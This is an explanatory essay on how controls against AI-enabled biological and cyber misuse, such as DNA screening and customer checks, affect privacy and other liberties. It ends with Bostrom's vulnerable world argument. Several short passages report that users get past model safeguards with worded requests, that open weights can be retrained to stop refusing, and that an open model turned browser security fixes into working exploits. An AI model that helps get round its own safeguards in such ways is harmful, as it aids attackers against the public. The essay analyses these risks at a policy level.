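# Civil liberties costs of societal resilience strategies against AI-enabled misuse

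## Why preventing AI misuse could mean watching purchases

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give expert-level help with biology, chemistry and computer security to almost anyone who asks. Most of those who ask are students, scientists and engineers, but a few may want to poison or infect people or hack computers. Because AI companies cannot reliably keep the knowledge from those few, some researchers and governments want sellers to monitor purchases of custom-made DNA, certain chemicals, laboratory machines and large amounts of rented computing power. This monitoring may stop an attack, but it also gives companies and the state information about many law-abiding buyers, which affects civil liberties such as privacy and the freedom to do research.

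Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that the word is political, since people disagree about what counts as harm, and they keep to cases that most people would condemn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also separate malicious use from malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

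Societal resilience, as used here, is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms that AI makes easier. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures under those four verbs, with checks on DNA orders under resisting, quarantine under absorbing, medicine stockpiles under recovering and stronger international rules under adapting. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "resilience" more narrowly, for a society's capacity to keep spotting new risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they worked. In the wider sense, a resilience programme may consist of vaccines and software updates, which need no customer files, or of identity checks on everyone who orders from a laboratory supplier.

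### How much AI helps attackers

In studies published in 2026, AI helped novices more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard computer-based problems, and those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, but the estimated gain on a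 typical task, about 1.4-fold, has a margin of error that includes no gain at all. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 get more of it right, so the trial probably understates the help available today. Trained people may be the more immediate concern. Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. AI's help with cyberattacks is clearer. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger. By October, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, researchers had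 used a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### The limits of safeguards inside the model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check questions and answers, and close the accounts of users who look malicious. These protections work best while the model runs only on the company's own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it in private. Users can also retrain it cheaply until it stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot take back such a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but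 a motivated one will find a copy elsewhere.

Open-weight models matter partly because they trail the best closed models by only months. Epoch AI (2026) put the average lag at four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests; for hacking skills the gap was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a longer lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can train on public questions. At the recent pace, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model would appear in open ones within a year. Extra computing power can shorten that lag. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that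 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers.

Closed models are vulnerable too. Users bypass their safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and thieves may steal the weights. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist later retraining ten times more effectively than protections added at the end, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Filtering the data protects the public only if every capable developer does it.

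Governments also could not easily supervise everyone who trains a model. The computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues expect that controlling any fixed level of ability would eventually mean controlling small firms and perhaps individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable. Controls on AI itself therefore restrict liberty too, and they restrict it more as models get cheaper.

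### From intention to harm

An attack takes more than an answer from a chatbot. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain", in which an attacker combines AI with other means, carries out the misuse and causes harm. For the attacker, the steps are intention, knowledge, materials, equipment, action and spread.

The prospect of prison may deter someone who wants to start a disease outbreak. If it does not, they need knowledge. AI can help them get it, though a model's refusal can hinder them. They also need biological materials and the equipment to handle them, which they often order from a company that can ask questions. A guard or an alert colleague may then prevent the release. After a release, the harm depends on how far the disease spreads, which early detection, quarantine, vaccines and drugs can limit.

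A cyberattack also requires knowledge of a flaw in some program, materials such as stolen passwords, and equipment, in this case a computer that may be rented. Prompt software updates and a second login check make the break-in harder, and dividing the network into sealed-off parts keeps the damage from spreading.

An attacker has to complete every step, so a defender who reliably blocks one stops the attack. For the same reason, more help with one step need not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody can check this forecast against a record of such outbreaks.

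### Why goods and computing power attract controls

A chokepoint is a good or service that attackers need and few suppliers sell, so a government can control its sale. Knowledge is a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy a file for free. Chemicals are easier to control because someone has to make, sell and deliver them. Arms control already relies on this difference. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts prohibited chemicals and their precursors, and does not try to suppress information about how toxic they are. A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be made into an explosive, a poison or a drug.

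In biology, the corresponding good is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist firms by sending them the sequence they want. Bengio and colleagues see great value in checking these orders because they think synthetic DNA probably offers the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen. Computing power plays a similar role in attacks that AI carries out. Attackers who want to run many copies of a downloaded model, or have it reason at length, may have to rent hardware from a cloud company. Checking these rentals would give less control than checking DNA orders, because some capable models don't need rented hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best AI from a year or less before.

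The published trials mostly leave out purchasing, so it is hard to tell from them how much a control on sales would add. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a list of stock to choose from. Reflection, an AI developer, had novices write a plan for a biological weapon and compared the help from its own model with that from a rival's. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the test did not capture access to materials or equipment, which some experts believe remains a serious obstacle. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on novices' lack of hands-on skill to prevent misuse, because they think the simplest forms need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, prevention would depend more on controlling supplies.

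According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the materials and technology used for biological weapons overlap so often with those used for ordinary research that harmful projects are difficult to distinguish from useful ones. Sellers often can't tell from the goods alone whether a purchase is dangerous, so attention shifts to the buyer.

### Four duties for sellers

A government can require a seller to refuse a sale, identify the customer, inspect the order, or record or report it. All four measures apply only at the point of sale, so they are much narrower than the mass surveillance whose justification the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored. They differ considerably in what they reveal about people.

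A flat ban on a product creates no records of buyers, because nobody is allowed to buy it, but it burdens people who had a good use for it. Once the law allows exceptions, such as for farmers or approved laboratories, an office has to decide who qualifies, which creates a register of permit holders.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to establish who a customer is and whether the purchase makes sense. Banks have long worked under such rules. The seller may collect the customer's name, address, employer, a copy of an identity document and an explanation of what the goods are for. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers could check their users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions, and they think many providers of computing power probably already run some checks of this kind. Every customer has to hand over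 the information, including the great majority who want something harmless.

In synthesis screening, a firm checks an order for custom-made DNA or RNA, and the person placing it, before filling the order. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A firm could make this comparison without knowing the customer's name, but the sequence may still reveal what a laboratory is working on, perhaps months before it publishes or applies for a patent. Inspection could be more intrusive with rented computing, because a provider that wants to know what a customer is doing may have to look at the customer's programs and data.

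When sellers record their checks on customers, the information remains on file after the sale. If a seller reports a suspicion, part of that file goes to the authorities, usually without the customer's knowledge, so the customer has no chance to correct a mistake. One purchase reveals little about a person, but ten years of purchases combined from several sellers may reveal an occupation, an illness or a line of research. Anderljung and Hazell raise the same problem when they discuss a database of everything a language model writes, which would let investigators trace a harmful text to its source. They acknowledge that the database raises privacy concerns and sometimes points to the wrong text.

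A screening law can impose one of these duties without the others. One such law could require a DNA firm to inspect every order, ask for identification only when a sequence matches, and delete the remaining orders within days. Another could require the firm to identify every customer and keep every order, which over time would produce something close to a national register of people who do biology.

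### Measures that need no customer file

Many resilience measures do not involve purchases. Bengio and colleagues list them alongside DNA screening and customer checks, although the two groups of measures produce very different records about individuals.

| Measure | Link in the chain | What it reveals about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Materials | The content of orders, and usually who placed them |
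| Know-your-customer checks | Materials, equipment | Identity, employer, stated purpose |
| Contact tracing | Spread | Who met whom, and who fell ill |
| A second login check | Action | A phone or device tied to an account |
| Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Spread | Nothing until treatment, then ordinary medical records |
| Finding and patching software flaws | Action | Nothing |
| Divided networks and offline backups | Spread | Nothing |
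| Less transmission of germs indoors | Spread | Nothing |

Contact tracing doesn't monitor purchases but still intrudes on privacy, so the intrusion isn't limited to controls on sales. Governments will often want both sales controls and other measures. When Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tested the checklist in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* on Australia, they found gaps in areas including stockpiles for health emergencies and the screening of chemical and biological purchases. Researchers dispute how far such adaptation could replace restrictions, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm. Patching software doesn't intrude on privacy, but users must get the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. The attacks on Firefox started from the published fixes and worked because users had not yet received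 them.

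## The liberties at stake

Checks on purchases can undermine people's privacy, anonymity, free inquiry, equal treatment and due process, and can give governments or firms too much power over everyone. Public debate tends to group all six harms under "privacy", which hides some of the most serious ones. For example, a measure may shut people out of science even if it reveals nothing about anyone.

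### Six separate costs

People lose privacy when information about them reaches someone who should not have it, or is used in a way that does not fit the setting in which they gave it. They lose anonymity when a seller or an official can link their actions to their name. A shop assistant who glances at a passport and writes nothing down ends a customer's anonymity but learns little else. If a DNA firm that has always known its customers' names starts sending their sequences to a government office, they lose privacy but not anonymity, which they never had.

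A curb on free inquiry stops people from studying, reading or making something lawful. Fear alone can do this, as when people give up lawful conduct because someone may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A flat ban on a chemical also curbs inquiry, but without reducing anyone's privacy.

Unequal treatment occurs when a rule burdens some people more than others without a difference in risk to justify it. A supplier that ships only to universities treats an independent researcher worse than a professor, even if it asks neither for more than an address. Due process is a person's chance to learn what the authorities suspect, see the grounds, respond, and have someone independent correct a mistake. A secret list of twenty customers whom no firm may serve denies those twenty people due process without affecting anyone else's data.

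Greater power over everyone is harder to notice because it may not have harmed anyone yet. Suppose a law lets a minister order cloud companies to cut off any customer immediately. Nobody has handed over any data and every account still works, but all customers now depend on the minister's restraint. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit consider that dependence itself a loss of freedom. Firms can gain similar power over people when only a few of them sell something that many people need.

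### Three invented buyers

Suppose a retired teacher who does chemistry in her garage wants a bottle of strong acid for etching metal, but the law allows sales only to businesses. She loses some of her freedom to inquire but keeps her privacy. The law may also treat her unequally, depending on the reason for the exception for businesses. Inspectors can visit a printing firm's premises, and if that lowers the risk of theft or misuse, the law has some basis for the distinction. If she can apply for a licence, she gets her hobby back, but the police hold her name, her address and perhaps a note of her criminal record. Many hobbyists would accept that exchange. If the licensing office turns her down without giving a reason, she also loses due process.

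A biologist whose university contract has ended rents a bench in a community laboratory and orders DNA for a harmless enzyme. He would gladly show the supplier his passport, CV and research plan, so he has no complaint about privacy. But the supplier's form requires an institution and the name of its safety officer. He has neither, so he cannot place the order. His order may carry slightly more risk than a professor's, because an institution provides supervision and a colleague may notice something odd. Still, the supplier has turned him away without learning anything about him in particular. If it also accepted a reference from the community laboratory, most of the inequality would disappear, though the supplier would have to collect more information about him.

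A student rents graphics chips for a thesis on how attackers trick AI models. She pays with her own card, so the provider already knows who she is and an identity check barely affects her. She loses privacy if the provider inspects her programs, which contain unpublished work. She loses due process if its software mistakes her experiments for an attack and suspends her account a week before the deadline, and nobody answers her emails. Her classmates may never notice, but they rent from the same few companies, which could do the same to them.

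Formal checks can also reduce these harms. Without a rule, sellers act on hunches, and a clerk may distrust a customer because of an accent or surname. A published test that applies to everyone may be fairer than the clerk's judgement, even though it collects more data.

### Privacy as a fitting flow of information

The biologist and the student gave their information to a company willingly, but they can still object to the company passing it on if privacy means more than secrecy. The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that people who gather and share information must respect the norms of the setting in which they do it. Some of these norms govern what it is appropriate to ask or reveal, and others govern who may pass the information on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor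 who may tell a colleague about a patient's symptoms and family history to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* divide a flow of information into five parts: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. When the biologist orders DNA, he sends the firm a sequence and an address on the understanding that it will use them to fill the order. If the firm forwards the same data to the police, the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed, so he has a privacy interest even in facts he disclosed himself. The transfer could still be justified under Nissenbaum's account. Doctors must report some infectious diseases despite medical confidentiality, and a match between the ordered sequence and a dangerous virus may be a comparable reason to share the data, whereas selling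 order histories to advertisers has no such justification.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, and mentions a systematic study of computer scientists that found no dissenters. The theory is harder to apply in new markets because, as a first approximation, the slides define a proper flow as one that conforms to entrenched norms, and cloud computing has few of those. Norms also shift. Bank customers have come to expect identity checks, and if DNA firms checked every customer for twenty years, the practice might pass the test merely because it was old. In her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum addresses this by also asking whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting. Scientists want both to keep unpublished work confidential and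 to prevent outbreaks, so two of them could apply her test to the same check and disagree.

### Having nothing to hide

Many people reply that a law-abiding buyer has no reason to care. Daniel Solove, a privacy lawyer, sets out their reasoning in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007): surveillance threatens privacy only if it uncovers something unlawful, which nobody has a right to keep secret. In a shorter essay, *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'*, he quotes a reader of his blog who asked whether people with nothing to hide would let him photograph them naked and show the neighbours. This objection works only against people who claim to have no secrets at all. A supporter of purchase checks can make the narrower claim that software compares each order with a list, a person looks only at the matches, and the honest customer loses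 very little compared with the deaths that the check might prevent.

Solove answers that the nothing-to-hide argument treats privacy as a way of hiding bad things. According to IAPP's *Nothing to hide argument flawed* (2011), a summary of one of his essays, he thinks the argument leaves out the freedoms that intrusions erode, such as speech and association. Solove also thinks Kafka's *The Trial*, where a man cannot find out what a court knows about him, depicts the problem better than Orwell's novel about constant watching. Officials can combine harmless facts into a revealing profile, put them to new uses, or act on an error that the person never sees. Any of these can harm someone with no guilty secret. Solove's reply is a strong objection to files that sellers keep and share, but a much weaker one to an automatic check that leaves no record, because officials then have nothing to combine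 or reuse.

### The case of Steve Kurtz

Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, co-founded the Critical Art Ensemble, a group that makes art about biotechnology. He kept bacteria for this work at home, where his wife died of heart failure in May 2004. Her death led to a federal investigation into whether he was a terrorist, Beebe and Herbeck (2008) reported in the *Buffalo News* story *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*. Another *Buffalo News* story, *Federal judge dismisses mail and wire fraud charges against SUNY Prof*, describes agents from the FBI's Hazardous Materials Response Unit collecting biological evidence at the house.

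In June 2004 prosecutors charged Steve Kurtz not with terrorism but with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud, over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008) notes that the bacteria were harmless and that Kurtz wanted them for an educational exhibition. According to Common Dreams (2008), the Patriot Act, the US counter-terrorism law of 2001, raised the maximum sentence from five years to twenty. Ferrell was preparing for his second stem cell transplant in seven years when the indictment came. He had three strokes during the proceedings, one of them major, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour to avoid a long trial.

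Kurtz refused any deal. On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008) explains that this means the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if Kurtz had committed all of them. The Justice Department did not appeal within the thirty days allowed.

Investigators had good reason to ask about bacteria found in a house where someone had just died, but the four-year case that followed is harder to defend. Unlike a customer on a secret list, Kurtz at least knew the charges and could answer them before a judge. His case began with a death, so it is poor evidence of how often purchase checks would lead to mistaken prosecutions. A purchase record might even have helped him by showing the agents on the first day that the bacteria were harmless.

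### Evidence that people hold back

Few people will face an investigation like this one, but many more may change what they do because they fear one. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have read or said. Researchers got a chance to measure it in June 2013, when leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's online surveillance programme PRISM.

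Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views. The articles matched terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests moderate worry.

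Penney used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. His equation has this form:

Views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

The coefficient β₂ measures the immediate jump or drop, and β₃ measures the change in slope. Views fell immediately by 995,085, over 30% of the total for May. Two wars in Gaza had drawn many readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. The drop shrank to just under 25%, but the trend reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

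Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June, so fear of surveillance cannot explain the entire drop. To get a better comparison, Penney compared the 30 articles with the highest privacy ratings with articles on security agencies. The privacy-sensitive articles lost 26% of their traffic and the security articles 19%. After he corrected for correlation between neighbouring months, the figures were 25% and 7%. The privacy-sensitive articles therefore lost between 7 and 18 percentage points more, depending on the statistical model. Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, lost only 2%.

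*Detecting and Gauging Impact on Wikipedia Page Views* (2019) rates this use of comparison articles as more robust than a plain before-and-after count. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also praises the method, but notes that Penney had only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That move should have reduced visits to the comparison articles too, so it could account for the extra loss only if readers interested in terrorism switched faster than others. Penney's data end after fourteen months, so the downward trend may not have lasted.

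Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker recalls that Marthews, who ran a campaign group, thought beforehand that there might be an effect, while she doubted it. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of personally embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble.

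After the leaks, searches for terms more likely than average to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. The same test on June 2012, when nothing comparable had happened, found no effect. US searches for terms that might cause trouble only with a friend did not fall significantly, which fits a fear of government better than a general rise in caution. Google publishes an index, not search counts, so the 10% does not show how many people changed their searches. The two studies also share an event and a government word list, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would.

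Most people report little change when pollsters ask them directly. Among Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes, Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% said they had changed their use of technology at least somewhat, and 17% their use of search engines. People may have become more careful without noticing or admitting it, but it is also possible that most carried on as before.

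A 2026 experiment by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, comes closer to showing cause. The researchers sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt randomly assigned participants to read either a news article that mentioned the collection of personal data or one on the same subject that did not. After the data-collection articles, people felt less comfortable sharing opinions, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and less comfortable searching for or disclosing sensitive information. The effects were small, and participants who received more of these articles were not consistently less comfortable than those who received fewer. The paired articles could also differ in more than whether they mentioned data collection. In one pair, the first article covered a new abortion ban and the second covered women who deleted period-tracking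 apps because of it, which might make readers uneasy for other reasons.

Other experiments have found no effect. Festic and colleagues list a study of 500 mostly female Austrian students in which teaching about data collection did not significantly change behaviour. Overall, the research supports a modest chilling effect that varies between people and may fade.

These studies cover reading, searching and posting, and purchases may differ. Wikipedia's readers learned of a secret programme and could only guess at its reach, whereas DNA buyers can know in advance what the supplier will check and why, which might make them less afraid. But buyers must give their real names, and a scientist who needs a listed sequence may choose an easier project instead.

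### The image of a balance

A security measure may take liberty from a few people and make everyone else safer. Politicians often describe the choice as a balance between liberty and security, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) that this image is misleading because it implies that the same people give up liberty and gain security. Under a strict DNA rule, for example, biologists without an institution bear most of the burden, while the whole population shares the benefit. Such a transfer can be fair, as when the state refuses a driving licence to someone with poor eyesight, but its supporters owe a justification to the people who lose liberty.

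Waldron also asks whose security improves, and against whom. People need protection from their own government as well as from terrorists, and a state with more power to prevent attacks has more power it can abuse. Giving up liberty also may not make people safer. Screening DNA orders prevents little if an attacker can use a supplier that doesn't screen, although voters may feel safer because the government has acted.

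Other writers share his doubts about the image. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the idea of a trade-off from the image of a pair of scales and criticizes both. Lawfare's *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the image keeps returning after people reject it, above all in arguments about surveillance.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that privacy and free inquiry are of no use to people who have been killed. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers this argument, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue's claim that people cannot enjoy any right without basic security. Survivors of an engineered epidemic would lose liberty too, since a government might confine millions of people to their homes, which would restrict them far more than an identity check on a DNA order. The strength of this reply depends on how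 likely such an epidemic is and whether the checks would prevent it.

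## The vulnerable world argument for mass surveillance

Few people would accept constant surveillance to prevent ordinary crime, but more might accept it to prevent a billion deaths. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that if some future invention let almost anyone kill on that scale, governments would have to be able to watch everyone all the time. He does not say that they should start now, which both his critics and his admirers sometimes overlook.

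### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If somebody does, there will be no way to put it back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

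Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. The US government might have banned nuclear physics, but the secret would have leaked or scientists abroad would have rediscovered it, and officials could not have confiscated every piece of glass. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and the survivors would have lived with paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since the alternative is that law and order collapse.

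The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population.

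Bostrom calls the way the world works today the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Human motives also vary widely. Many people pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

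### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and only one of them makes a strong case for watching individuals.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops every attack in advance |
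| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global rules, with penalties afterwards |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if every developer shares it |

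AI-enabled misuse by individuals belongs to type 1. More domestic surveillance might increase the danger of type 2a, since the deadliest wars in history depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively.

A technology can create a type 1 vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, so Bostrom doubts that this would be a type 1 vulnerability. If the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions after one release, it would be, because only one group would need to succeed.

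Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He estimates that persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the type 1 danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. One might be enough, or it might take thousands who each destroy a city, and he treats each tenfold step between those extremes as about equally likely.

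For example, suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, a range of four tenfold steps. If some measure leaves only r attackers, the chance that they are enough is:

log₁₀(r) ÷ 4

Police who caught half of all would-be attackers would be doing impressive work, but with 5,000 attackers left, the chance would still be 92.5%. Stopping 90% of all attackers cuts it by a quarter, stopping 99% by half, and stopping 99.9% by three quarters. The figures are invented, but they show why Bostrom asks for policing of "extremely high reliability".

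### The high-tech panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and may question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Other staff and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the ways a government could use the system.

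Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. However, the $140 is a hypothetical price, and it leaves out any loss of freedom.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the system if they waited for a black ball to appear. It would take many years to build and make reliable, and the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it largely unused, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready for anyone willing to use it for tyranny.

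Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and make people guarded and bland. A world government could become a single point of failure, because a bad ideology that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. He says little more about these dangers, partly because he thinks readers already know them, and he considers fully weighing them to be outside the scope of his paper.

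### The argument in six premises

Bostrom does not present a single proof. Someone who wanted to argue from his paper that governments should build the system now would need all of these premises:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone will discover an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that are already everywhere.
2. Some people would use it, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.
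3. No milder measure would prevent the catastrophe.
4. Constant surveillance of everyone, in every country, would prevent it.
5. Governments would not have time to build the system after the discovery.
6. The harm that the system prevents outweighs the harm that it does, including the danger of tyranny.

Bostrom leaves the first premise open and declines to judge the last, so he does not reach the conclusion. He claims only that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance, whose strength is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has about twice as strong a reason as someone who gives it 5%, and both may still find the reasons against surveillance stronger. The reason also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and not the use of the tags against shoplifters or protesters.

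Readers have disagreed about whether the paper advocates mass surveillance. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask in their subtitle whether policies for humanity's survival safeguard humanity or globalise power. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that they misunderstand Bostrom. He argues that Bostrom's measures raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, so the panopticon is necessary only if the world is unlucky. The text supports this defence, but Bostrom published it in a policy journal, under a box of policy implications, and closed by advising people with influence over policing and global governance to consider fundamental changes, so a hurried official could easily take it as a recommendation for mass surveillance.

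### Whether such a technology has to arrive

Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls its rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis and suspects that many technologists assume it. He cites Admiral William Leahy, a US military chief who knew explosives well and predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Before physicists understood the nucleus, the idea that two lumps of metal could destroy a city would have seemed absurd. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sands and no free oxygen. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but learning more chemistry would bring them closer to being able to burn everything.

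The historical record is some evidence against the argument, since people have made hundreds of millions of inventions without ending civilisation. By a standard statistical rule, after n draws without a black ball, the share of black balls is unlikely to exceed about 3/n. A black ball is therefore unlikely on the next draw, but not necessarily over the next n draws. If the share were 3/n, those draws would have a 95% chance of producing one. The record may also be a poor guide because newer inventions are more powerful, and because only civilisations that survive can look back on their record.

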